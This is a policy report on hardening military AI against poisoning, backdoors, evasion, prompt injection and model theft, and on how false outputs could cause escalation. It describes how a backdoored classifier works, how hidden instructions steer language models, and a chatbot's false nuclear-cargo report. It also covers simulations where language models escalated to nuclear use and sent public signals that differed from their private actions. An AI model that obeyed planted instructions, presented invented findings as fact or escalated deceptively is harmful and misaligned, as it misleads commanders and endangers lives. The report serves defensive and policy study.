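# Securing military AI systems against attack and manipulation to reduce the risk of unintended escalation

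## What AI security is meant to prevent

Military AI security is the protection of armed forces' artificial-intelligence systems against people who want to deceive, corrupt, copy or disable them. Armed forces use AI, or plan to use it, for logistics, mission planning, navigation, target identification and processing battlefield data. These systems include software that steers a vehicle or weapon and decision-support systems, which gather, interpret or rank information for a human who decides. A faulty output from either kind can have effects far beyond the unit that relied on it, because a rival state sees the resulting action and usually cannot tell that a fault caused it.

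Some security researchers have linked securing military AI systems to preventing war. They are concerned about unintended escalation, in which a conflict starts or grows although no government chose that result. In this scenario, an attacker manipulates a military AI system into giving a false output, and people or a machine act on it. The other side responds to what looks like a hostile move, and the conflict grows. Hardening means changing a system, its data or its surroundings so that attacks succeed less often or do less damage. Its purpose here is to stop this sequence before anyone has a false output to act on.

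### From a false output to a wider conflict

In *AI and International Security*, a 2023 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas describes how an attack on a military AI system could lead to escalation. A combat drone is tracking a fleet of military vehicles. A third party has gained access to the drone's image classifier and subtly changed which objects in its dataset are labelled "enemy". The classifier mistakes civilian buses for military vehicles and sends alerts to a remote command post. The operation is moving fast and the system reports high confidence, so the operators approve the strikes. Puscas expects such an attack to escalate a conflict quickly, perhaps well beyond its original targets, and expects suspicion of an unknown saboteur to make the fighting harder to end.

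In a variant of the same scenario, the attacker cannot get into the software and instead paints military insignia on the buses. The classifier makes the same mistake, but this time the operators realise it is wrong, hold their fire and switch the recognition software off. A successful attack on a model need not lead to further harm if someone catches the false output in time.

Both cases are hypothetical, and the later steps of the chain would not necessarily follow from the earlier ones. Puscas notes that accidental wars and inadvertent escalation have been relatively rare, and that leaders under high tension have usually looked for a way out. *AI and International Stability* (2021), written by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, gives a reason to doubt that this record will hold. A human officer can set aside an order that no longer fits the situation,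 whereas an autonomous system carries out its programming regardless. Hardening AI systems therefore lowers the risk of war only to the extent that false outputs would otherwise have led to clashes, and we cannot learn from scenarios how often that would happen.

Hardening military AI systems against attack does not address escalation risks that arise without one. CNAS warns that systems which are robust, secure and working as designed could still speed up combat until humans lose control of escalation.

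### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

In *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force, RAND defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The Air Force asked for the study after a 2004 war game in which escalation ran out of control and surprised both players and controllers. Under this definition, the threshold depends on the participants' own judgments, so they may disagree about where it lies.

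Accidental escalation results from a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act. Puscas gives the example of a surveillance drone patrolling a contested border at a tense moment. Its vision-based navigation fails over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and villages, and the drone strays into the neighbour's airspace. The neighbour mistakes the intrusion for a provocation and responds with force.

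Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts deliberately and the other side takes the act more seriously than the state expected. For example, a state might destroy a radar that it regards as ordinary air defence. If its rival also uses that radar to watch for nuclear attack, the rival might conclude that a nuclear strike is coming.

Tampering with AI can cause escalation directly or by misleading commanders. An attacker who corrupts a drone's navigation may directly cause a border incident. An attacker who corrupts an intelligence system may lead commanders to put their forces on alert as a precaution, and the rival may mistake the alert for preparation to attack. Puscas cautions that intentional and unintentional escalation are not always separate categories. The second case is an example, because the commanders act deliberately but on false information. Efforts to secure military AI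 should therefore include software that isn't attached to a weapon.

The gravest form of unintended escalation involves nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures for warning of nuclear attack and directing nuclear forces. In *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, Saltini (2024) observes that nuclear-armed states hesitate to put AI into the critical functions of NC3. She is concerned about the intelligence and surveillance systems that feed it. By compromising those systems, an adversary could corrupt the information entering the warning chain without attacking a nuclear system, and leaders may then perceive an imminent threat that does not exist and respond to it.

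### Why integrity matters most

Computer security has three traditional aims. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. Integrity means that data and outputs stay correct and free of tampering. Availability means that a system works when its users need it. Puscas and Saltini both apply this division to AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute NIST's classification of attacks on AI, uses nearly the same division, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality.

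A breach of confidentiality may expose the classified data used to train a model. An attack on availability may halt the software that manages supplies and leave units short at a critical time. Puscas also describes "sponge" inputs, which make a neural network consume so much energy and computing time that it slows down. An attack on integrity may cause a system to identify friendly forces as hostile.

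An attack can lead to escalation only if the system produces a false output, which is an integrity failure, and somebody believes it. Operators generally notice when a system stops working and can turn to other sources, but a corrupted system keeps running and attaching confidence scores to its answers. According to Puscas, an operator who approves targets from far away may take significantly longer to understand that something is wrong. People in high-pressure situations may also trust AI systems more, which could make errors harder still to notice. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads them to give orders based on false outputs.

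The other two aims also matter, because a stolen model helps an attacker prepare a deception, and the sudden loss of a warning sensor in a crisis could look like the start of an attack. Saltini adds that cascading failures across networked forces could weaken a state's conventional deterrence so badly that, in an extreme case, the state would consider a limited nuclear strike to restore it.

### How attacks on AI differ from ordinary hacking

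Five kinds of attack account for most of the concern.

- Data poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns, so that it behaves wrongly later. Changing the labels on one class of objects during training can be enough.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A malicious contractor could, for instance, train a drone's classifier to pass over any vehicle that carries a certain marking.
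- An evasion attack leaves the model alone and alters what a finished model receives as input. In one experiment that Puscas cites, researchers 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle from various angles and in various lighting.
- Prompt injection works on language models, which process and generate text. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.
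- Model theft (also "model extraction") means sending a model many inputs and recording its answers until the attacker can build a close copy. The copy then serves as a practice target.

An ordinary hacker usually gets into a system by exploiting faulty code or a stolen password, but several of the attacks above do not require getting in. Puscas explains that an attacker could make a spy drone misclassify its targets by breaking into the company that develops it and studying the model there, or by altering public data used to build the model. Paint on a vehicle may also be enough to cause the error. In that case, the drone's code runs exactly as its programmers wrote it, and a search of the network would find no intruders. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the difference to the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, which allows attacks that traditional software does not face.

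A software maker can often patch an ordinary flaw, but a weakness in a model comes from what the model has learned, so the developer may have to retrain it. One method, adversarial retraining, adds examples of an attack to the training data so that the model withstands that attack better. Puscas warns that the retrained model may fit the known attack too closely and cope worse with others, or may lose more performance than users will accept. She considers some weaknesses of machine-learning systems insurmountable, which is a good reason to define hardening as making attacks succeed less often and do less damage, rather than as immunity.

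Attacking an AI system tends to take less effort than defending it. Puscas cites a study of evasion attacks in which several versions were built in a single afternoon, each with fewer than 20 lines of code. Where many drones share code, a method that works on one may work on all of them. But poisoning can require large amounts of data, and an attacker who knows little about a model may need many rounds of trial and error to work out how its developers built it. A closed military system should make that harder. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks have worked under real-world conditions, though their opening examples are civilian, such as autonomous cars swerving into oncoming lanes and a classifier mistaking stop signs for speed limit signs.

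Militaries have to secure the computers around an AI system against conventional hacking, as well as securing the AI itself. Saltini points out that denial-of-service attacks and ransomware threaten AI as they threaten any other software, and an attacker who wants to poison a dataset may well begin by breaking into the server that holds it.

### Hardening and confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step in which states share information, communicate or restrain themselves to lower the risk of war by misunderstanding. It differs from arms control, in which states agree to give up certain weapons or uses of them. Most CBMs are voluntary, which makes them easier to join. Puscas (2022) acknowledges in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that this also makes them harder to verify and open to selective compliance or outright deception.

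The idea of confidence-building measures took shape after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted that they might go to war, but both wanted any war between them to be deliberate, not accidental. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their ships and required regular consultation. The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomatic language at the Helsinki conference of 1975, where 35 states committed to exchange information about military activities, announce them in advance and let others observe them.

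The record since then is mixed. CNAS notes that the border agreements between India and China did not prevent the clashes of 2020, but the norms they promoted, under which both sides generally avoided firearms, probably kept the death toll down. In cyberspace, CNAS found that the major powers had no clearly shared interest to build on, which is an awkward precedent for any measure on software security.

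Unlike confidence-building measures (CBMs), hardening does not depend on other states. An air force that cleans its training data lowers the risk of false target reports whether or not anyone abroad hears of it. It also has reason to keep the details secret, since they would help an attacker. A hotline, by contrast, needs another state to take part. CNAS does count unilateral steps as CBMs, but it uses "unilateral" to mean that a state acts without waiting for an agreement, for example by publishing how it tests its military AI. Such a step still works through what other states learn from it.

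A state may harden its military AI systems in secret and make war less likely without reassuring its rivals. It may also falsely announce that its systems are secure, and reassure a rival that ought to be worried.

Rival states might cooperate out of shared interest. If a false alarm in one country could lead it to strike another, the second country is safer when the first country's warning systems resist deception. Yet the second country may want those systems to be weak once a war begins. CNAS describes a similar dilemma in testing, where a state that helps its adversary test AI properly makes that adversary less prone to accidents but its weapons more effective.

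### Where the proposal came from

No single work set out the whole argument. In 2021 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) provided the framework, a set of possible confidence-building measures (CBMs) for military AI. To address the technology's limitations, it suggested that states stress the importance of testing, publish their testing procedures, agree on standards and share civilian safety research. It also suggested rules for the behaviour of autonomous systems. CNAS treated security as one of the qualities that testing should establish before deployment, but did not propose a separate measure for it.

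Puscas drew the most direct link between AI security and confidence-building measures (CBMs) in half a sentence of her 2022 framing paper for UNIDIR. She named guidelines for the cybersecurity of AI systems as one agenda around which states could develop CBMs, but did not say what the guidelines should contain. Her 2023 study described how attacks on AI, inherent technical failures, and problems between humans and machines could all contribute to miscalculation and escalation. She deliberately proposed no measures in that study, leaving them to later talks among governments and other parties.

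Saltini's March 2024 commentary for the European Leadership Network made the causal case most explicitly. She wanted Western states to develop metrics for how a cyber vulnerability would affect each area in which they use AI, to keep human oversight and the ability to return to manual control, to fund research on defences, and to keep AI out of critical nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) functions. A government could take all of these steps without telling a rival, and Saltini did not present them as confidence-building measures.

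## Finding the systems whose compromise could start or widen a conflict

Armed forces use AI for more tasks than they can protect to the same standard. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace*, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues sort these uses into six groups: command and control, intelligence, autonomy, logistics, training, and organisational support such as recruitment, medicine and finance. They warn that adversaries may target support software just as they target front-line systems, because a force needs it to mobilise. But compromising a valuable system may still be unlikely to start a war. For example, corrupting an army's payroll software could do the army real damage without giving any rival a reason to respond.

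### Five questions for each function

Reviewers ranking systems should list functions, not products, because one model may do several jobs that carry different risks. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a crisis exercise in which a technical expert made this point about algorithms that predict attacks. Analysts who use such an algorithm to confirm what they already suspect may take a false prediction as proof, whereas analysts who treat its predictions as ideas to check lose some time.

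For each function, the reviewer answers five questions.

1. What does the output feed? The reviewer follows it to every person, weapon and database that receives it, including software that merges it with other data.
2. Who acts on it? A weapon may act by itself, or an analyst may pass a report to a minister. It matters what other evidence that person has.
3. How fast do they act? If a check takes ten minutes and the response takes two, the check offers no protection.
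4. Can anyone undo the act? A supply convoy can turn round, but nobody can recall a strike. Commanders can stand down forces on alert, although the rival may already have reacted.
5. How would a rival read it? The answer depends on the place, the forces involved and what the rival already fears.

A false output can start or widen a conflict only if someone acts on it, nobody corrects it in time and the rival responds. The chances of these three steps multiply, so one reliable check can make a dangerous-looking function fairly safe. A reviewer who added up a score for each answer would miss this. Where nobody knows the answer to a question, the reviewer should assume the worst plausible one until somebody finds out.

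### The questions applied to four functions

The table gives rough answers for a typical force. A reviewer would replace them with answers for a particular system in a particular place.

| Function | What it feeds | Who acts | Time to act | Reversible? | How a rival might read the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Judgments that an attack is under way | Watch officers, then national leaders | Minutes to a few hours | An alert partly, a launch not at all | Preparation to strike first |
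| Intelligence analysis | Threat reports, alert levels, other software | Analysts, commanders, ministers | Hours or days, less in a crisis | Usually, until forces move | Mobilisation |
| Targeting and autonomous patrol | Weapons and vehicles | Operators or the machine itself | Seconds to minutes | A strike not at all, an intrusion partly | Deliberate attack or provocation |
| Logistics | Supply, transport and maintenance plans | Staff officers and crews | Hours or days | Usually | Often invisible, though large movements may look like mobilisation |

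Early warning belongs at the top of the list for a nuclear-armed state. Radar, infrared and sonar sensors send data to analysts, who judge whether an adversary has launched a nuclear weapon or is preparing to. Machine learning could make this faster and help analysts notice unusual behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026, Texas National Security Review) points out that there is no large record of nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train such a model on simulated data, which makes flaws more likely. Adversaries or third parties might also hack or spoof it. If a state trusted the model enough to remove its watch officers, nobody would be there to doubt a false alarm, as a Soviet officer did in 1983.

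Attackers could also raise the risk of conflict by reducing trust in a warning system. Wehsener and colleagues argue that tampering with the data that nuclear command relies on could make commanders more inclined to use their weapons before losing them. They report that Russia's military fears both missing a real attack and raising a false alarm.

Intelligence analysis usually leaves more time for checking, but it influences many more decisions. When software merges several sources into one assessment, analysts and policymakers often see only the result. According to Wehsener and colleagues, they may not know which data went into it or whether someone manipulated the data. Puscas adds that fake material in public sources can end up in military intelligence, which relies heavily on such sources. A tool that helps set alert levels should rank close to early-warning systems, while one that sorts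 old documents can rank much lower.

Targeting and patrol systems leave the least time. Puscas describes a hypothetical case in which an air-defence system around a military base mistakes an unusual glare on the horizon for a missile attack. It has eight seconds to respond and begins launching interceptors. Other states' warning systems detect the interceptors, and those states may order a counter-attack. To cause the same misreading, an attacker would need to fool the system for only a few seconds. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe a related danger, sometimes called a "flash war", where two sides' automated systems react to each other faster than commanders can intervene.

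The reviewer should rank the same patrol software separately for each place where a force uses it. A navigation error over a training range far inland may lead to the loss of one drone, while the same error along a disputed border may cause an international incident.

Logistics usually ranks last, since staff can often correct a wrongly assigned shipment before it does much harm. But Puscas gives an example where they might not, a malfunction in an AI system that collects sensor data to plan the maintenance of fighter jets. The fault may only put the system out of use, or it may lead to a failure during a bombing exercise, possibly killing people. If that exercise took place near a rival's territory, a maintenance error could become a border incident. Logistics software should rank higher wherever a mistake could put armed forces in the wrong place or make a weapon fail in use.

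### How conventional systems affect nuclear decisions

A system outside NC3 can influence nuclear decisions, for example through a shared network. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) discusses the US Department of Defense's 2022 Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy, which aims to connect information from all domains of warfare so that commanders can decide faster. The strategy relies on AI to organise and analyse the data, and one of its five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. Software that a contractor wrote for conventional operations could then supply information that nuclear commanders use.

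Shared networks also make it harder for an attacker to limit an attack's effects. Wehsener and colleagues write that under Russian doctrine any attack on Russia's NC3 could justify nuclear use. An intruder who wanted only to disrupt conventional operations might break into a network that also carries nuclear communications, and the defender might conclude that its nuclear forces were the target.

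Nuclear risk can rise even where no network connects nuclear and non-nuclear forces. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025) identifies several ways this could happen. Non-nuclear AI may leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A decision-support system may push a leader towards acting by giving recommendations that nobody can explain. Autonomous systems that could find and destroy nuclear weapons may also threaten a state's second-strike forces, the weapons it expects to survive a first attack and use in retaliation.

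Second-strike forces matter to this ranking because states watch for threats to them. If an attacker corrupts a surveillance model and it sends drones towards a rival's mobile missile launchers, the drones' owner may see a navigation fault, while the rival may see the start of an attempt to disarm it. Puscas notes that some states might respond to better conventional weapons by accepting limited nuclear use against a stronger opponent. For such states, the answer to the fifth question would be alarming even if the act were entirely conventional.

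Horowitz describes how the speed of conventional war could also lead to escalation. Leaders who fear losing within hours may adopt launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land, or authorise lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Both policies leave less time to discover that a warning was false. A reviewer should therefore find out whether a state has adopted either policy before ranking its warning systems, and repeat the ranking if that changes.

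### AI inside nuclear command and control

Wehsener and colleagues carried out their study at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a research organisation, with funding from the US State Department. They divide NC3 into four activities where AI might help: detecting signals, supporting decisions, identifying targets, and transmitting orders to the forces. They found that nuclear systems already used AI, mainly to sort large amounts of information. In American decision support, they expected AI to keep processing and presenting information without automating the decision. They could not establish how much early-warning systems used machine learning.

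Less is public about other countries. The IST study reports that Russia uses AI for data analysis, mainly in early warning, and that China has reasons to adopt AI for early warning because its military worries about missing a stealth attack. France and Britain publish too little for outsiders to judge. Horowitz notes that France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions. Such promises may still permit AI in the sensors and intelligence systems that inform those decisions.

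Wehsener and colleagues ran a table-top exercise with American officials and AI researchers to study how people would use such systems. The players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. Over several rounds, the organisers introduced AI into nuclear systems, merged its data streams and connected them to decision support. They then simulated attacks on that support before adding targeting tools.

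The players trusted human sources more than machine sources and tended to discount the AI's output. They feared data poisoning most when policymakers depended on a single system that merged several data streams. They worried that policymakers might doubt a system with little credibility when it was right and trust it when it was wrong. Some wanted to keep the AI running during the crisis to measure its accuracy, but were not comfortable using it. The players largely accepted a tool for reducing casualties but were divided over one that estimated the risk of escalation.

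These results suggest that distrust offers only partial protection. An attacker who cannot persuade leaders to believe a false warning may still persuade them to ignore a true one. The evidence is limited, since it comes from one exercise with invented countries and unusually many AI specialists. The organisers thought that decision-makers with little technical background would probably have produced very different results, and they left open whether familiarity with AI would reduce distrust.

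### Reasons to think the danger is overstated

Horowitz gives several reasons why AI might not raise nuclear risk, or might even lower it. Many of the alarming arguments assume that governments will act against their own interests. Militaries want their weapons to work and want to control them, especially the most destructive ones. They test new systems, and the American armed forces have already been slower to adopt AI because it is hard to test fully. Leaders also generally want to keep their options open in a crisis, which gives them a reason not to let a machine decide.

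Horowitz also doubts that AI will soon make nuclear forces easy to destroy. To eliminate a rival's mobile launchers, an attacker would have to track them all at once across a large country, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Submarines would also be hard to track, because underwater drones have limited power and cannot communicate easily, and watching even the known sea passages would require a very large number of sensors. He adds that states already plan for conventional defeat, so a fast-moving war would not automatically undermine nuclear deterrence.

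If a model recognises a launch sooner, leaders could have longer to question the warning before they must respond. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) lists better strategic warning among AI's benefits, but it also describes new vulnerabilities that could raise the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. The benefit depends on whether leaders use the extra time to check the evidence or commanders come to expect a faster decision.

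The claim that leaders avoid tying their hands has an exception. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports survey experiments with British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. In a limited set of circumstances, respondents found nuclear threats more credible when an automated launch system backed them, because a leader with less control would find it harder to back down. A government that wanted to coerce a rival might therefore see some advantage in automation. However, the surveys measured how people judged threats, not whether a government would build such a system.

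The reassuring arguments are also stronger for some states than for others. Horowitz expects governments that are confident in their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI. Those that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. He thinks a technology is most dangerous early on, when people trust it more than its performance justifies and automation bias is most likely. He acknowledges the lack of evidence on either side, since states have only begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems.

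His case depends heavily on militaries being careful with nuclear weapons, and they may be less careful with an intelligence tool or a patrol drone that nobody regards as nuclear. The reasons for optimism therefore apply best to automated launch, which few states seem likely to adopt, and less well to the ordinary systems that supply information to nuclear decision-makers. Reviewers should spend much of their effort on those systems.

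### When two alarms depend on one model

The United States requires two systems to determine independently that an attack is under way. This rule, known as dual phenomenology, protects against an error in either system but not against common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent safeguards fail together because they share a component.

Suppose a hypothetical warning system runs regular checks, and an attack is under way in 1 of every 100,000. Each sensor channel detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of checks when there is no attack. The chance that an alarm is real equals true alarms divided by all alarms. In 100 million checks, there would be 1,000 real attacks and 99,999,000 checks without one.

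| Evidence | True alarms | False alarms | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One alarm | 1,000 × 0.99 = 990 | 99,999,000 × 0.001 = 99,999 | 990 ÷ 100,989 ≈ 1% |
| Two independent alarms | 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 980 | 99,999,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 100 | 980 ÷ 1,080 ≈ 91% |
| Two alarms from one compromised model | 990 | 99,999 | 990 ÷ 100,989 ≈ 1% |

A single alarm is weak evidence because attacks are so rare that false alarms greatly outnumber real ones. A second alarm from an independent channel accompanies only about one in a thousand false alarms but nearly all real ones. If both channels send their data through the same compromised model, they raise the same alarms, and the second adds no evidence. Leaders who believed the channels were independent would think an attack was 91% likely when the true figure was still about 1%.

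Even a partly shared source of false alarms makes simultaneous alarms from two channels weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose that 1% of each channel's false alarms come from a common fault that triggers both, and the rest occur independently. If both channels raised an alarm, the chance of a real attack would be about 47%. If the common fault caused 10% of false alarms, that chance would fall to about 9%.

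The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely leaders thought an attack was beforehand. In a crisis, they may assume that an attack is under way in 1 of 1,000 checks rather than 1 of 100,000. One alarm would then mean about a 50% chance of a real attack, and so would two alarms from the same model. The 0.1% rate covers only accidental false alarms, but an attacker who controls the shared model could wait for a crisis and trigger both alarms when leaders were most likely to believe them.

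The same attacker could also hide a real attack. If each channel misses one attack in 100, two independent channels would both miss one in 10,000, but two channels that share a model would both miss one in 100.

Models that serve both channels deserve protection first, because an attacker who corrupts such a model leaves no independent check. If the corrupted model serves only one channel, the other can still contradict it. A force could give each channel its own model, but it would then have to build, test and protect two models, and they might make the same mistakes if they learned from the same data.

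### Where the ranking goes wrong

The accuracy of a ranking depends on how well the reviewer knows what the systems share. Two warning tools from different companies may use the same base model, training images or software for merging data. One false report can reach a commander through two intelligence systems and look like two pieces of evidence. A reviewer who studies each AI component alone will also miss problems caused by interactions between components. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that these interactions can create new kinds of failure and new security weaknesses when militaries combine AI components into larger systems.

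Reviewers can find hidden dependencies by working backwards from each important decision, tracing every piece of evidence to its sensor and every model to its training data and supplier. They can also corrupt one component in a test copy of the system and record which alarms and reports change. If two supposedly independent alarms change together, the reviewers have found a shared component and should move it to the top of the list. Secrecy can hinder this work because the people who run one programme may not have permission to see another.

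Rankings also go out of date when someone adds a function after the review. A maintenance tool might begin sending readiness figures to an intelligence system, which uses them to estimate how soon forces could fight. The maintenance model has not changed, but its errors can now affect an alert. Analysts may also start using a tool to confirm attacks when it was meant only to flag possible ones, without anyone recording the change.

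A new location can have a similar effect. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that a system tested successfully in a desert may not perform as well in snow, and this becomes a practical problem when allies share models. A force should repeat the ranking whenever a system gains a new user, receives new training data, moves to a new region or loses a human check. Whoever approves new data connections is well placed to enforce this, because a new connection often makes a minor function important.

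## Separating attacks from errors and biases

A false output can have the same consequences whether or not an attacker caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause. Protecting a model against tampering does not stop the model from making mistakes of its own or an officer from accepting them unchecked. Anyone deciding how much to spend on security therefore needs some idea of how many dangerous false outputs come from attacks.

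### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military falsely claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources. All four said that US forces moved towards intercepting the ship, but according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it.

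Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's account, says the error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

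CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has said which checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. The retellings also disagree on who combined the public and classified material. Most say that the chatbot did, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says that the analyst fed it the mixture. This matters for security because, if the chatbot fetched its own public sources, an outsider could have planted false material for it to find.

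None of these accounts mentions an attacker. An attack is still possible, but the more likely explanation is a hallucination, in which a language model states something false as fact. One of CNN's sources said that hallucinations had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

A source also told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgment. Officials caught the error before anyone boarded the ship, and a boarding might have led to nothing worse than a diplomatic protest. Even so, the incident is stronger evidence than the hypothetical examples of drones and buses in most of the literature, because a false output actually got from one analyst's screen to armed forces preparing to act on it.

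### Which safeguards would have helped

| Step | A safeguard that might have stopped the error | Is it a security measure? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst asked a chatbot about the cargo | Testing the chatbot beforehand on manifests whose contents experts already know | No, it measures accuracy |
| The chatbot misidentified the cargo | Making the analyst find the supporting passage in the original documents | No, though it would also expose some attacks |
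| AI put the finding into a standard format | A label saying that a chatbot made the identification | Partly, since security can stop people removing or forging the label |
| The analyst circulated the report | Review by a second analyst who sees the manifest but not the chatbot's answer | No, though it would also expose some attacks |
| Forces prepared to board | Examining the original evidence before acting against another state's ship | No, and a late check of this sort is what caught the error |

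Security measures in the strict sense would include vetting the chatbot's supplier, confirming that nobody had altered the model, and filtering its inputs for hidden instructions. These measures guard against interference, but nobody has reported any, and the chatbot could have made the same mistake even if they had worked perfectly.

Security teams keep logs to trace intrusions, and that practice might have helped here anyway. If a log had linked the finished report to the analyst's question and the documents behind it, any reader who opened the log would have seen that the nuclear claim came from a chatbot.

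The formatting step probably did more damage than it appears. Ynetnews describes the standard report as a kind of document that military decision-makers are used to trusting, and Hindustan Times writes that officials treated this one as regular intelligence. The players in the Institute for Security and Technology's crisis exercise could discount AI output because they knew which information came from a machine. The readers of the ship report apparently did not know this until officials investigated, so any distrust of AI could not protect them.

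The analyst also had no common rule to follow. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI systems with different safety rules, and that no single standard exists for checking their output. Meanwhile, use of AI was growing quickly. In January the Pentagon announced a strategy to give AI tools to about 3 million military and civilian staff, and TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million of them used its GenAI.mil service within five months. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports findings by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Nothing published connects those vacancies to the ship incident. But an office that writes and enforces rules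 for checking AI output is a safeguard against this sort of error, and a budget for AI security would not normally pay for it.

An attacker who wanted to cause the incident could have published a false document about the ship's owner or cargo and waited for a chatbot to find it. The rest could then have happened as it did. Restricting the public sources that a chatbot may use would make the first step harder, and the checks further down the table would apply whatever the cause.

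However, checking against the original documents catches a model's mistakes more reliably than it catches a well-prepared deception. When a model invents a fact, nothing in the originals supports it, and an analyst who looks will probably notice. But an attacker can plant several documents that support one another, so an analyst who checks them finds what appears to be confirmation.

### Three kinds of bias

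An error is a single wrong answer, while a bias is a systematic tendency to err in one direction, which shows only across many answers. The chatbot may have misread one manifest, or it may tend to read any ambiguous industrial cargo as weapons components. One incident is not enough to tell which. Asking again may expose a chance error, but a biased model is likely to repeat its mistake.

A planted bias is one that an attacker introduces into a model, for example by poisoning the training data so that the model more often labels ships under a certain flag as military. Security can reduce planted biases directly by keeping attackers away from the data and the model and by detecting changes they make.

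A model can acquire the same bias from data that nobody has tampered with. If most of the available photographs of a rival's ships come from naval exercises, the model may learn to associate that rival's flag with warships. Security measures do almost nothing to prevent this. A digital signature on the model's file, for instance, proves that the file is the one its developer released, but that file already contains the bias. Developers can reduce the bias with better data or further training, or the military can choose not to use the model for that task.

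Security can still stop attackers from exploiting a learned bias. If an attacker knows that a model recommends harsher action when time is short, they might only need to put a false deadline in one of the messages it reads, without altering the model itself. Blocking that message would not remove the bias, and a real deadline would still trigger it.

The third source of trouble, automation bias, lies in people. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that several of CNN's sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and that some officials said the technology was pressuring analysts to work faster. These are impressions rather than measurements, and the players in the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise erred in the opposite direction. Both accounts may be right, because an analyst who uses a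 tool every day to meet deadlines is in a different position from an official who first encounters it in a simulated nuclear crisis.

Hardening the model against attack, for example by protecting its files, does not reduce automation bias, and could increase it if users take "secure" to mean "accurate". A force can measure the bias by giving two groups of analysts the same cases, some containing false claims, and showing only one group the model's answers. If analysts working alone accept 5% of the false claims, and those shown model answers supporting these claims accept 15%, the difference of ten percentage points is the automation bias.

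Investigators who find a skew in a model's outputs can narrow down the cause by running the same inputs through a copy obtained directly from the developer. If only the copy in service is skewed, someone has probably altered it or a local update has gone wrong. If both are skewed, the cause could be training data that nobody tampered with or an attack before release. Investigators then have to examine the data itself, and they may never find the cause. A commander who must decide quickly whether to rely on the model needs to know about the skew more than its cause, but the cause determines what to repair and whether to suspect an enemy.

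### Language models in simulated crises

The evidence that language models lean towards escalation concerns learned bias, because researchers tested the models as their developers supplied them. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of invented nations and let them interact. Most of the models escalated, suddenly and in no reliable pattern, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Those models are now well out of date, so newer work is more useful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts the study's design to examine legal risk and regional bias, and describes a scoring system that tracks escalation over time.

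In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

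At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when they were losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other stepped down only 25% of the time.

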